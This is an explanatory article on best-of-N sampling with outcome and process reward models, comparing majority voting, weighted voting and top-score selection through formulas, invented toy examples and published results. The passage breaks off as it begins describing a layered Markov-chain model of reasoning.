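# Best-of-N sampling with outcome and process reward models: does selection favor common answers?

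## What are best-of-N sampling, outcome reward models and process reward models?

Best-of-N sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model, called the *generator*, writes N separate solutions to one question. A second model, called the *reward model* or verifier, scores each solution, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The solutions available at the final choice make up the *pool*. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a finished solution. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after every step, so it can also score an unfinished solution.

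Verifiers for mathematical reasoning go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which also introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used the same problems to compare final-answer labels with human labels on individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) repeated the comparison on the harder MATH benchmark with far more human labels. The methods are still in use, and *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) classes them as "external" test-time scaling, which uses extra computation to sample and score answers, whereas "internal" scaling has the model write one long chain of thought.

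Majority voting, by definition, selects the most common answer among the generator's samples. Whether the other selection rules also favor common answers depends on what the reward model has learned and on where in the process its scores apply.

### Many solutions from one model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every possible next token a raw score $z_i$, and the software turns those scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is:

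$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Near $T = 0$, the model picks the top-scored token at each step, so N runs give roughly N copies of one solution. At $T = 1$, it samples tokens according to its own probabilities. One different token early on, such as one that sets up an equation differently, can change the rest of the solution.

Cobbe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0 when the model had one guess and 0.7 when it had a hundred. Uesato and colleagues used 1.0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range for generating diverse solutions.

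Training the generator for longer can also reduce the variety of the candidate pool, before any reward model scores it. As Cobbe and colleagues trained their generator for more passes over the same data, its one-guess accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply, so they stopped after two passes.

### Three rules for choosing

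Write the pool as solutions $y_1, \dots, y_N$ with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$. Best-of-N returns the solution with the top score:

$$\hat{y} = y_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\max_i \, r_i$$

A majority vote ignores the scores and returns the most frequent final answer. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum is a plain count:

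$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

A weighted vote adds up the scores behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a] \, r_i$$

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and it is still often called self-consistency. They hypothesized that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for a single solution at temperature 0.

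The vote succeeds if the right answer is the most common single answer, even without an outright majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a generator that is right 30% of the time and whose errors spread over many values. The handbook also states that accuracy improves monotonically with N, but this can't hold for every problem. When the generator's most common answer is wrong, sampling more answers makes the vote more likely to be wrong. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) pointed to this kind of failure and proposed the weighted vote to fix it.

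Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the generator's own probability for the solution, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%, no better than counting votes. The probabilities were nearly all alike, so they did little to separate good solutions from bad ones. A second model, trained as a reward model, has to supply the missing information.

The handbook is imprecise when it calls majority voting "equivalent" to best-of-N with an outcome reward. The two would be equivalent if the reward were the number of solutions in the pool that agree, but a trained ORM scores each solution using only the question and that solution. Majority voting uses the counts and ignores the content, whereas best-of-N selects on content, so frequency helps an answer only by giving it more chances at a high score. The weighted vote uses both counts and content, and reduces to a majority vote if every score is the same.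 Both kinds of vote need final answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers, while best-of-N can also pick among proofs or essays.

### How an ORM learns

Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem, compared each final answer with the known one, and labeled the whole solution 1 or 0. Then they trained a second language model, with one extra numerical output, to predict the label. Its output is an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. They fitted it by squared error. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, give cross-entropy as the common choice for labels of this kind:

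$$L = -\left[\, y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r) \,\right]$$

Here $y$ is the label and $r$ the predicted score. The loss grows very large when the model is confident and wrong.

This procedure doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out still gets a label of 1. The ORM then learns from it as if the reasoning were sound.

### How a PRM learns

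A PRM needs a label for every step, and two quite different kinds of label are in use.

A *correctness label* records whether the step itself is right. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution. They counted every step before the mistake as correct and every step from the mistake onward as incorrect, which gave them 9,856 step labels over 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions from human labelers, who marked steps positive, negative or neutral and, in nearly all of the data, stopped at the first negative step. After each step, their PRM outputs a probability that the step is correct.

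A *value label* records how often the generator reaches the right answer from a given step. To compute one without human labeling, researchers cut a solution off after step $t$, let the generator finish it many times, and count the correct answers. If 4 of 16 continuations end correctly, the label is 0.25. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) built its PRM from such continuations, after a PRM trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* turned out to be easy to exploit. According to the paper, this was probably because those labels described solutions by GPT-4, while its own generator was a PaLM 2 model.

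The two labels can disagree about the same step. If a first step is correct but unusual, and the generator rarely reaches the right answer from it, its correctness label is 1 but its value label is close to 0. Liu and colleagues note that a logically correct step need not be more likely to lead to a correct answer. This matters for whether selection favors common answers, because a value label depends on both the step and how the generator tends to continue from it, whereas a correctness label is meant to depend only on the step.

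### What the label records and where the score applies

What the training label records doesn't determine whether a reward model scores finished or unfinished solutions, but people often use "outcome" and "process" as if each word specified both.

The clearest mixed case is the outcome-supervised value model of Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. It trains on nothing but final answers, exactly like an ORM, and then scores partial solutions during a search, like a PRM. The reason this works is short. During training the model makes a prediction at every step of a sampled solution, and the target at every step is the same 1 or 0, depending on the final answer. Suppose a certain opening $x$ turns up in $n_x$ training samples, of which $c_x$ end correctly. The squared error over those samples,

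$$\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} \big(f(x) - y_i\big)^2,$$

is smallest when $f(x)$ equals the average of the labels, $c_x / n_x$. That average is the share of solutions with this opening that came out right. So a model trained on final answers alone learns, for a partial solution, an estimate of the chance of later success, which is the same quantity that value labels measure directly. In practice a long opening rarely occurs twice, so the estimate leans on the network generalizing from similar openings.

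Yu and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision suits search better than process supervision, because it trains a model to predict whether a partial solution will reach a correct final answer, while step-correctness labels only assess what is already written. This argument applies to PRMs trained on correctness labels but not to PRMs trained on value labels, which also predict whether the final answer will be correct. Each value label is estimated from many continuations, while outcome supervision uses only one.

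| Model | What the label records | Where the researchers applied the score |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier of Cobbe and colleagues | final answer right or wrong | finished solutions |
| PRM of Lightman and colleagues | step right or wrong | finished solutions |
| PRM of Uesato and colleagues | steps so far right or wrong | finished solutions, and single steps when generating training data |
| PRM in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* | chance of later success | finished and partial solutions |
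| Value model of Yu and colleagues | final answer right or wrong | partial solutions, then the finished ones |

The training label does not fully determine what a reward model's score measures. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They thought this might be specific to GSM8K, where it is hard to reach the right number through bad reasoning.

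### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs one score per solution, but a PRM gives one per step. *Adaptive Rectification Sampling for Test-Time Compute Scaling* (2025) lists the usual ways of combining the step scores: taking their minimum, taking their product, or using only the last one.

The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. If each step's score is the probability that it is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that every step is correct. The product also penalizes longer solutions. With every step at 0.95, a five-step solution scores 0.77 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.36. Lightman and colleagues noted this bias but found little practical difference, with 78.2% of problems solved using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

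The last-step score makes sense for a PRM trained on value labels, because at the last step the model sees the whole solution and estimates whether its answer is right. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found it the best of the options for its PRM. If a PRM instead scores each step on its own merits, the last step can score well even after an earlier mistake. The choice of reduction should therefore depend on the type of label, and it is risky to carry a reduction over from one PRM to another.

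### A pool of eight

Suppose a baker makes 5 trays of 16 rolls, sells half of them in the morning and sells a quarter of the rest in the afternoon. How many are left? The baker starts with 80 rolls, has 40 after the morning and sells 10 in the afternoon, so 30 are left. An easy mistake is to calculate the afternoon's quarter from all 80 rolls, which leaves 20. A rarer mistake is to forget the morning sale, which leaves 60.

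Suppose the generator writes eight solutions of three steps each: count the rolls, work out the sales, subtract. All the scores below are invented.

| Solution | Final answer | ORM score | PRM step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.95, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.90, 0.30, 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
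| 4 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

The majority vote returns 20, the answer in four of the eight solutions. Best-of-N with the ORM returns 60, because solution 8 has the top score of 0.90. Best-of-N with the PRM returns 30 under the minimum or the product, because solution 5 scores highest on both. Under the last-step score it returns 60, because the final subtraction in solution 8 is tidy and the low score comes one step earlier.

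The weighted vote with ORM scores gives 1.30 to 20, 1.85 to 30 and 0.90 to 60, so it returns 30. Adding two more solutions that end in 20, each with an ORM score of 0.30, raises the total for 20 to 1.90 and switches the weighted vote to the common wrong answer, though no existing score has changed. Best-of-N still selects the same solution. The reduction matters here too. Summing the PRM's last-step scores over the original eight solutions gives 20 a total of 2.35 and 30 a total of 2.30.

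Solution 8 is a small example of over-optimization, or reward hacking, in which selecting more strongly for a high score no longer improves correctness, or reduces it. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model overrates.

### One round of step-level beam search

Step-level beam search uses a PRM's scores while solutions are still being generated, whereas best-of-N selects only after every solution is finished. The beam search procedure in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* has two settings, the number of candidates $N$ and the number of continuations $M$ sampled from each candidate that is kept. With $N = 8$ and $M = 4$, it runs as follows.

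1. The generator writes eight versions of the first step.
2. The PRM scores all eight.
3. The search keeps the best $N/M = 2$ and discards the other six.
4. From each survivor the generator writes four versions of the next step, which brings the number of partial solutions back to eight.

The search repeats the scoring, discarding and extending until the solutions are complete, with a limit of 40 rounds in that paper. A weighted vote among the final eight candidates then picks the answer. "Beam width" means the number of continuations per survivor in that paper, but the number of survivors in others. Uesato and colleagues used an extreme version to generate training data, sampling 96 candidates for each next step and keeping one.

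In the baker's problem, a search that discarded low-scoring candidates after the second step would very likely have dropped solution 8, whose second step scored 0.20, before scoring its last step at 0.90. It would also drop a sound solution whose second step was scored too low, even if its later steps would have scored well.

Ordinary beam search, an older text-generation technique, ranks candidates by the generator's own probability, so it favors likely text. The search can instead rank candidates by a PRM's scores. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compared the two rankings in the same search with three generators. With four beams, accuracy stayed flat or fell when candidates were ranked by the generator's probability, and rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points when they were ranked by a PRM.

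### Coverage, diversity and three kinds of narrowing

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which the pool holds at least one correct solution. Other names for it are pass@N and oracle accuracy, and Cobbe and colleagues write test@N. It sets a ceiling on every rule that picks from the pool. For a single problem where each sample is right with probability $p$, the chance that N independent samples include a correct one is

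$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

At $p = 0.05$, a single sample is correct 5% of the time, but 100 samples include at least one correct solution 99.4% of the time. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of samples needed to reach a target probability $C$, which is $\log(1-C)/\log(1-p)$ rounded up. For $p = 0.05$ and $C = 0.95$, this gives 59 samples. If the samples include a correct solution, a perfect scorer would find it, whereas a majority vote might well miss an answer that appears in only one sample in twenty.

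*Answer diversity* is how many different final answers a pool contains and how evenly the solutions are split among them. The baker's pool has three different answers, which appear four, three and one times. *Path diversity* is how much the solutions' reasoning differs, whatever their answers. For example, solution 5 might subtract both sales from 80 while solution 6 reaches the same answer by taking three quarters of 40. A pool can therefore have high path diversity even if every solution gives the same answer.

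When someone claims that selection "narrows" a model's output, at least three different things could be meant.

The generator's samples may contain fewer distinct answers or fewer distinct paths. A low temperature or overtraining the generator can cause this. Best-of-N cannot cause it within a run, because choosing which of the eight solutions to return does not change the set.

Selection can make the answers returned over repeated runs less varied, but that alone is not evidence that it favors common answers. Suppose the generator's long-run rates for the baker's problem match the pool above, and each run draws a fresh pool. Single samples return 20 half the time, 30 three times in eight and 60 one time in eight. A majority vote over large pools returns 20 almost every time, while best-of-N with a scorer that reliably ranks correct solutions first returns 30 almost every time. Both methods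 reduce variety about equally, but the majority vote shifts the output toward the most common answer and best-of-N shifts it away.

A search may reduce the variety of solution paths. After the first cut in the beam search above, every later candidate starts with one of two first steps, however many continuations the generator writes. The eight finished solutions may still reach different answers, but none of them can use an approach that needed a different first step.

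## What does picking the highest-scored sample do to the mix of answers?

Best-of-N doesn't change the generator's samples, so coverage is $1-(1-p)^N$ under any selection rule. But over many runs, the distribution of returned answers can differ greatly from that of the samples.

### The distribution of returned solutions

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out that distribution exactly. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the generator writes solution $y$. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all N samples do, which happens with probability $F(y)^N$. Subtracting the cases where all N score strictly lower leaves the probability that the winner is $y$ itself, provided no two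 solutions have exactly the same score:

$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Take a problem on which 60% of the generator's samples give one common wrong answer, 10% give the right answer, and 30% are scattered over other, rare wrong answers. Suppose for now that the score depends only on the final answer. If the reward model ranks the right answer first, then $F = 1$ and $F^- = 0.9$, and best-of-N returns it with probability $1 - 0.9^N$, which is again the coverage formula. If, with the same generator, the reward model ranks the common wrong answer first and the right answer second, the right answer's probability is $0.4^N - 0.3^N$. At N = 4 that is under 2%, and best-of-N returns the common wrong answer 97% of the time.

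The formula also limits how far selection can promote a rare solution. Best-of-N can only return a solution it has drawn, so $\pi_N(y)$ is at most $N\,\pi(y)$. With 16 samples, a solution that the generator writes once in a thousand tries is returned at most 1.6% of the time, even if the reward model gives it the highest score. Selection has no matching limit on how far it can demote a common solution, and a low enough score can nearly eliminate one.

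### How far the output moves from the generator

The usual summary of the whole shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each returned solution, take the factor by which best-of-N has made it more likely than it was in a single draw. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor. Several earlier papers gave a formula for it as an exact value, and Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound:

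$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_N(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_N(y)}{\pi(y)} \;\le\; \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The right-hand side can be derived by giving each solution a rank $u$, the share of the generator's samples that score below it. If individual solutions are all very improbable, the rank of a single sample is uniform between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of N has density $N u^{N-1}$. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a solution at rank $u$ by $N u^{N-1}$, and the logarithm of this factor is $\log N + (N-1)\log u$. The average of $\log u$ for the best of N is $-1/N$, which gives the formula.

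With natural logarithms, the bound is 0.64 at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16, 3.62 at N = 100 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. It grows slowly because doubling the number of samples adds at most about 0.7.

The bound is tight when the pool almost never contains the same text twice. If no solution has probability above $\delta$, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For long solutions that each have a probability below one in a million, this gap is less than 0.0005 at N = 16. The bound is loose when a few outputs carry most of the probability. In the simplest example from Beirami and colleagues, the generator has two equally likely outputs, and the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the bound grows without limit as N increases. They also found the bound loose at around 20 samples for a prompt asking for the capital of France. In math problems, probability is often concentrated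 on fewer final answers than full solutions. Merging all the texts that end in the same answer can lower the divergence but never raise it, so the mix of answers may change much less than the bound allows.

KL divergence measures the size of the shift, not its direction, and the bound holds for any reward. Beirami and colleagues tested it with the generator's own log-likelihood as the reward, which makes best-of-N return the most likely sample in the pool. They also tested a reward for brevity, which need not favor likely text. Their win-rate result calls for the same caution. The returned solution outscores a fresh sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or 94% at N = 16, but these wins are on the reward model's own score and can be almost guaranteed even when the solutions are often wrong.

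### A verifier that can only pass or fail

In this version of the problem with the 60% wrong answer, the reward model gives only two scores, pass and fail. It passes right solutions 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, and best-of-N breaks ties at random. Here is what happens to 100 samples on average.

| Answer | Samples | Samples that pass | Share of passing samples |
|---|---|---|---|
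| Common wrong answer | 60 | 18 | 50% |
| Right answer | 10 | 9 | 25% |
| Scattered wrong answers | 30 | 9 | 25% |

Doubling N doubles every count but doesn't change the last column. At N = 16, coverage is about 81% and there is almost always at least one passing solution, yet best-of-N returns the right answer only a quarter of the time. At N = 1,000, coverage is almost complete, but best-of-N is still right only a quarter of the time.

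*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a verifier of this kind. Write $\tau$ for the rate at which right solutions pass and $f$ for the rate at which wrong ones do. A single sample is right and passes with probability $a = \tau p$, and it passes at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. The chance of returning a right solution by picking at random among those that pass is then

$$\frac{a}{s}\,\Big[1 - (1-s)^N\Big].$$

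The bracket is the chance that at least one sample passes. It quickly approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so more samples can't raise the result above $a/s$, which here is 0.09/0.36, or 25%. The paper also bounds the loss from false passes at $N$ times the false-pass rate. If that rate is one in a thousand, the loss with 16 samples is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a small pool behaves almost as if the verifier never passed a wrong solution. If the rate is 30%, the bound is above 100% beyond three samples and guarantees nothing.

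Before scoring, the odds of the right answer against the common wrong one are 1 to 6. A right solution is three times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so the odds among passing solutions improve to 3 to 6. Drawing more samples doesn't improve these odds further, because there is still only one piece of evidence about each solution. For the right answer to become more common than the wrong one among passing solutions, right solutions would have to be more than six times as likely to pass, which means a false-pass rate below 15%.

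In this example, selection lowers the common answer's share from 60% among the generator's samples to 50% among the returned answers, and raises the right answer's from 10% to 25%, so it doesn't favor the common answer. The common answer is still returned most often because it started so far ahead. Someone who looked only at the returned answers could easily conclude that best-of-N reinforces the generator's most common answer, even though selecting by the verifier's score reduced that answer's share.

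### The same verifier with graded scores

Suppose the reward model now gives a number instead of a pass or a fail. The scores of wrong solutions follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of right solutions have the same spread and a mean of 1.8, so a right solution outscores a wrong one in about 90% of pairs. Passing every solution that scores above 0.52 would give almost exactly the verifier of the last example.

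At a score of $x$, the density of right solutions relative to wrong ones is

$$\frac{e^{-(x-1.8)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{1.8x - 1.62}.$$

A score of 2 is about 7 times as likely for a right solution as for a wrong one, a score of 3 is 44 times as likely, and a score of 4 is 265 times. The pass/fail verifier treated all three as the same pass. The winning score has to be above roughly 1.9 to overcome the common wrong answer's 6-to-1 lead. N affects the chance that the winner is right only because larger pools have higher winning scores. Numerical integration gives the following rates.

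| N | Coverage | Right answer returned, pass/fail | Right answer returned, graded | Common wrong answer returned, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 4 | 34% | 21% | 28% | 48% |
| 16 | 81% | 25% | 56% | 29% |
| 100 | over 99% | 25% | 87% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 25% | 98% | 2% |

Once there are about eight samples, picking the highest-scored one yields the right answer more often than the common wrong one, although the right answer is still just as rare among the samples.

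This result depends on the assumption of equal spread, which keeps the ratio rising as the score increases. If the scores of wrong solutions have a longer upper tail, the highest scores can belong to errors, and drawing more samples then makes the results worse. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a related case in which quality varies continuously and the score has a correlation $\rho$ with it. The average gain in quality from best-of-N was $\rho$ times the expected maximum of N standard Gaussian draws, so a score with a correlation of 0.5 yielded half the gain of a perfect one, even with 4,096 samples. In this setting, noise reduces the benefit of selection but never reverses it. According to the paper, learned reward models do worse than this under heavy optimization.

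### Draws in best-of-N, sums in a weighted vote

An answer's frequency affects best-of-N in one way only, through the number of draws the answer gets. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, put this as a race between two maxima. If the pool has $N_c$ right solutions and $N_w$ wrong ones, best-of-N succeeds when

$$\max(r^c_1, \dots, r^c_{N_c}) > \max(r^w_1, \dots, r^w_{N_w}).$$

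The expected highest score among right solutions rises when there are more of them or when they score better, and the same is true of wrong solutions. If right and wrong solutions have identical score distributions, every sample is equally likely to be picked, so best-of-N returns the right answer exactly as often as a single sample does.

In the graded example, the right answer becomes more likely to be picked as the number of samples grows, because each extra draw raises an answer's expected top score by less than the one before. With 20 samples, the common wrong answer gets about 12 draws and the right answer about 2. The highest of 12 Gaussian draws averages 1.63 points above the mean and the higher of 2 averages 0.56, so the wrong answer gains about 1.07 points from being six times as frequent. With 1,000 samples, the wrong answer gets about 600 draws and the right answer about 100,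 and the same sixfold advantage adds only about 0.6 points. The right answer's lead of 1.8 points in mean score is the same in both cases.

In a weighted vote, an answer's frequency matters as much in a large pool as in a small one. With many samples, an answer's total is close to N times its share of the pool times its mean score, so an answer that is six times as common wins unless its rival's mean score is more than six times as high. With the pass/fail verifier, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the totals per 100 samples are 18 for the common wrong answer and 9 for the right one. As the pool grows, the wrong answer wins more reliably, until the weighted vote almost never returns the right answer, which best-of-N returned a quarter of the time.

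The graded scores help the vote less than they help best-of-N. If the system converts each graded score into the probability that the solution is right, those probabilities average about 0.41 for right solutions and 0.066 for wrong ones. That ratio of 6.2 is barely enough for the right answer to win, and the vote stays close to a toss-up until the pool is very large. Best-of-N with the same scores is right 87% of the time at N = 100. It does better because it uses only the highest-scored solution, while the vote adds up the probabilities of all of an answer's solutions, including the mediocre ones.

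*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves the general version of this for votes. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a majority vote converges to a limit that depends only on the generator's distribution, while the limit for a weighted vote also depends on the reward model. If the reward model gives right solutions higher scores on average, the weighted vote has the higher limit over a whole set of problems, and weighted votes also did better throughout the paper's experiments. Weighting can still fail to help on a problem like this one, where the wrong answer is too much more common than the right one for the reward model's scores to make up the difference.

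When the right answer is already fairly common, summing the scores for each answer, unlike taking the maximum, protects it against one wrong solution with an unusually high score.

### Likely to be right, but not certain

Real reward models seem to fall between the two toy verifiers. Rakhsha and colleagues studied one question from the math section of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They drew 1,400 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and scored them with ArmoRM, an outcome reward model. A single sample was right 30% of the time. Best-of-N did much better, but its chance of success stayed below 80% even for large N. The scores of right and wrong solutions overlapped, evidently even near the top of the range, where right solutions dominate in the Gaussian example.

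One question could be a fluke, so they also estimated best-of-64's chance of success on 500 problems from the same set. The chance was between 0.1 and 0.9 on about 175 of them. For roughly a third of the problems, whether best-of-64 gets the answer right therefore depends a good deal on which 64 solutions the model happened to generate. The result in the pass/fail example also depends on the samples, with a different passing solution coming up on each run.

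Rakhsha and colleagues argue that on many such problems the right answer is nonetheless the single most likely output of best-of-N. Their evidence is a comparison that needs more information than a real system would have. With the output distribution of best-of-N known in advance, always returning its most likely answer gave an accuracy 5 to 10 percentage points higher than running best-of-N once. That is a net figure. Always returning the likeliest answer also throws away the problems on which best-of-N would have been right by luck, so the right answer must lead often enough to more than make up for those losses. (Their selection method, which gives the paper its name, estimates the likeliest answer by resampling the pool.)

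Best-of-N can make the right answer more likely to be selected, and even make it the most frequent selection, without making any single run reliable. The claim that best-of-N "returns the common answer" is ambiguous, because the most common answer among the samples can differ from the answer selected most often across runs. The two usually differ on the problems where best-of-N helps most.

### Coverage keeps rising and accuracy doesn't

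Accuracy over a whole benchmark is coverage multiplied by conditional selection accuracy, the chance of picking a right solution given that the pool has one. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of scaling studies, recommends reporting both factors along with the product. In the pass/fail example, conditional selection accuracy falls from 31% at N = 16 to 25% at N = 100, because the pools that gain their first right solution as N grows tend to contain only a few among many wrong ones.

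Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made this gap well known in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems from Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, best-of-N with ArmoRM, and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the rule that improved most only went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy. Dividing those accuracies by coverage shows that conditional selection accuracy fell from 49% to 42%.

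The plateau is unsurprising for majority voting, since one more rare correct solution doesn't change which answer is most common. It is more informative for best-of-N, where accuracy should have kept rising with N if the graded scores were well-behaved, but leveled off at around 100 samples. ArmoRM is a general-purpose reward model, so a verifier trained on these problems might have kept improving beyond that point.

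Where a program can check the work, the gap mostly disappears. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with test suites, Brown and colleagues raised the share of issues solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and the tests themselves identified the working fixes. (Not perfectly, as 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code.)

More recent work finds the same gap with stronger generators. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) took 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks of math, science and general knowledge. Average coverage was 91.9%. A single sample scored 68.4%, a majority vote 72.2%, and best-of-100 with a reward model from the top of a public leaderboard 72.7%. On the math benchmark, MATH500, the reward model reached 78.2%, compared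 with 78.0% for a single sample and 83.0% for a majority vote. Combining the verdicts of 33 reward models and language-model judges raised the average to 87.7% from the same kind of pool, so most of the missing accuracy was due to poor scoring. Coverage somewhat overstates the generator's ability, because three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and 100 guesses at a question with four options will nearly always include the right one.

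In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) broke the gap down by how often the right answer occurred. They used 441 hard geometry problems with numerical answers instead of multiple choice, and sampled 16 solutions to each from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained an ORM on 31,701 labeled solutions and applied every selection rule to the same saved samples. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the weighted vote's accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. At 16 samples, best-of-N was right on 36.5% of problems and the majority vote on 33.6%.

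Those totals make the rules look almost interchangeable. Sorting the pools by the number of right solutions in them tells a different story.

| Right solutions among the 16 | Top score at random | Best-of-16 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6.3% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| Two | 12.5% | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| Three or more | 45.7% | 67.7% | 75.6% |

When a pool has only one right solution, best-of-16 finds it more than twice as often as chance would, and the weighted vote does worse than chance. With three or more right solutions, the weighted vote is ahead. We would expect this pattern because best-of-16 picks the single highest-scored solution, while the weighted vote adds up the scores of solutions that share an answer. These results don't prove that frequency causes the difference, because problems with only one right solution are also harder. Yue and Qu found 75 problems whose number of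 right solutions changed between runs of the generator, and the weighted vote was 25 percentage points more accurate in the runs with three or more. But the quality of the solutions also changes between runs.

The table also shows how weak the ORM was at the selection best-of-N requires. When solutions to all problems were pooled, a right solution outscored a wrong one in about 82% of pairs. In the equal-spread Gaussian model, that accuracy would put a lone right solution ahead of 15 wrong ones about 35% of the time, but with the ORM this happened less than 15% of the time. The gap is probably partly because scoring easy problems higher than hard ones raises the pooled accuracy but doesn't help in choosing between solutions to the same problem.

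Coverage counts right final answers even when the reasoning behind them is unsound. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 judge the reasoning in 195 solutions with right answers, without telling it which answers were right, and it found only 12 supported by the premises. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, though about 12% of the rejections depended on facts about the diagram that the text didn't fully settle. Brown and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they read 105 right solutions to GSM8K problems by hand. Over 90% were sound, even on problems that the generator rarely solved. Grade-school arithmetic and hard geometry may differ here. If the geometry result is anywhere near correct, many of the "missed" solutions in those pools were right by accident, and it would have been reasonable for a reward model that evaluated the reasoning carefully to score them low.

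## Do reward models give higher scores to common reasoning?

In best-of-N, a common answer gets more draws, but each draw competes on its score alone. Selection can therefore raise a common answer above its share of the samples only if the reward model tends to score it higher. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, make the strongest case that reward models do this. Their paper, which appeared at a non-archival workshop of the 2026 ICML conference, studies a simplified model of reasoning. In that model, both outcome and process rewards rank common lines of reasoning above rare ones, so selection fails on questions that only rare reasoning can solve. (The paper also covers reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's own probabilities and is a separate matter.)

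### Reasoning as a path through layers

In the model, a solution is a walk through a series of states, each a whole assertion such as an equation or a sentence. The states are arranged in $L$ layers, with questions in the first and answers in the last, and every step moves to the next layer. The next state depends only on the current one, so the walk is a Markov chain. Bu and colleagues call the structure a tree-structured Markov chain.

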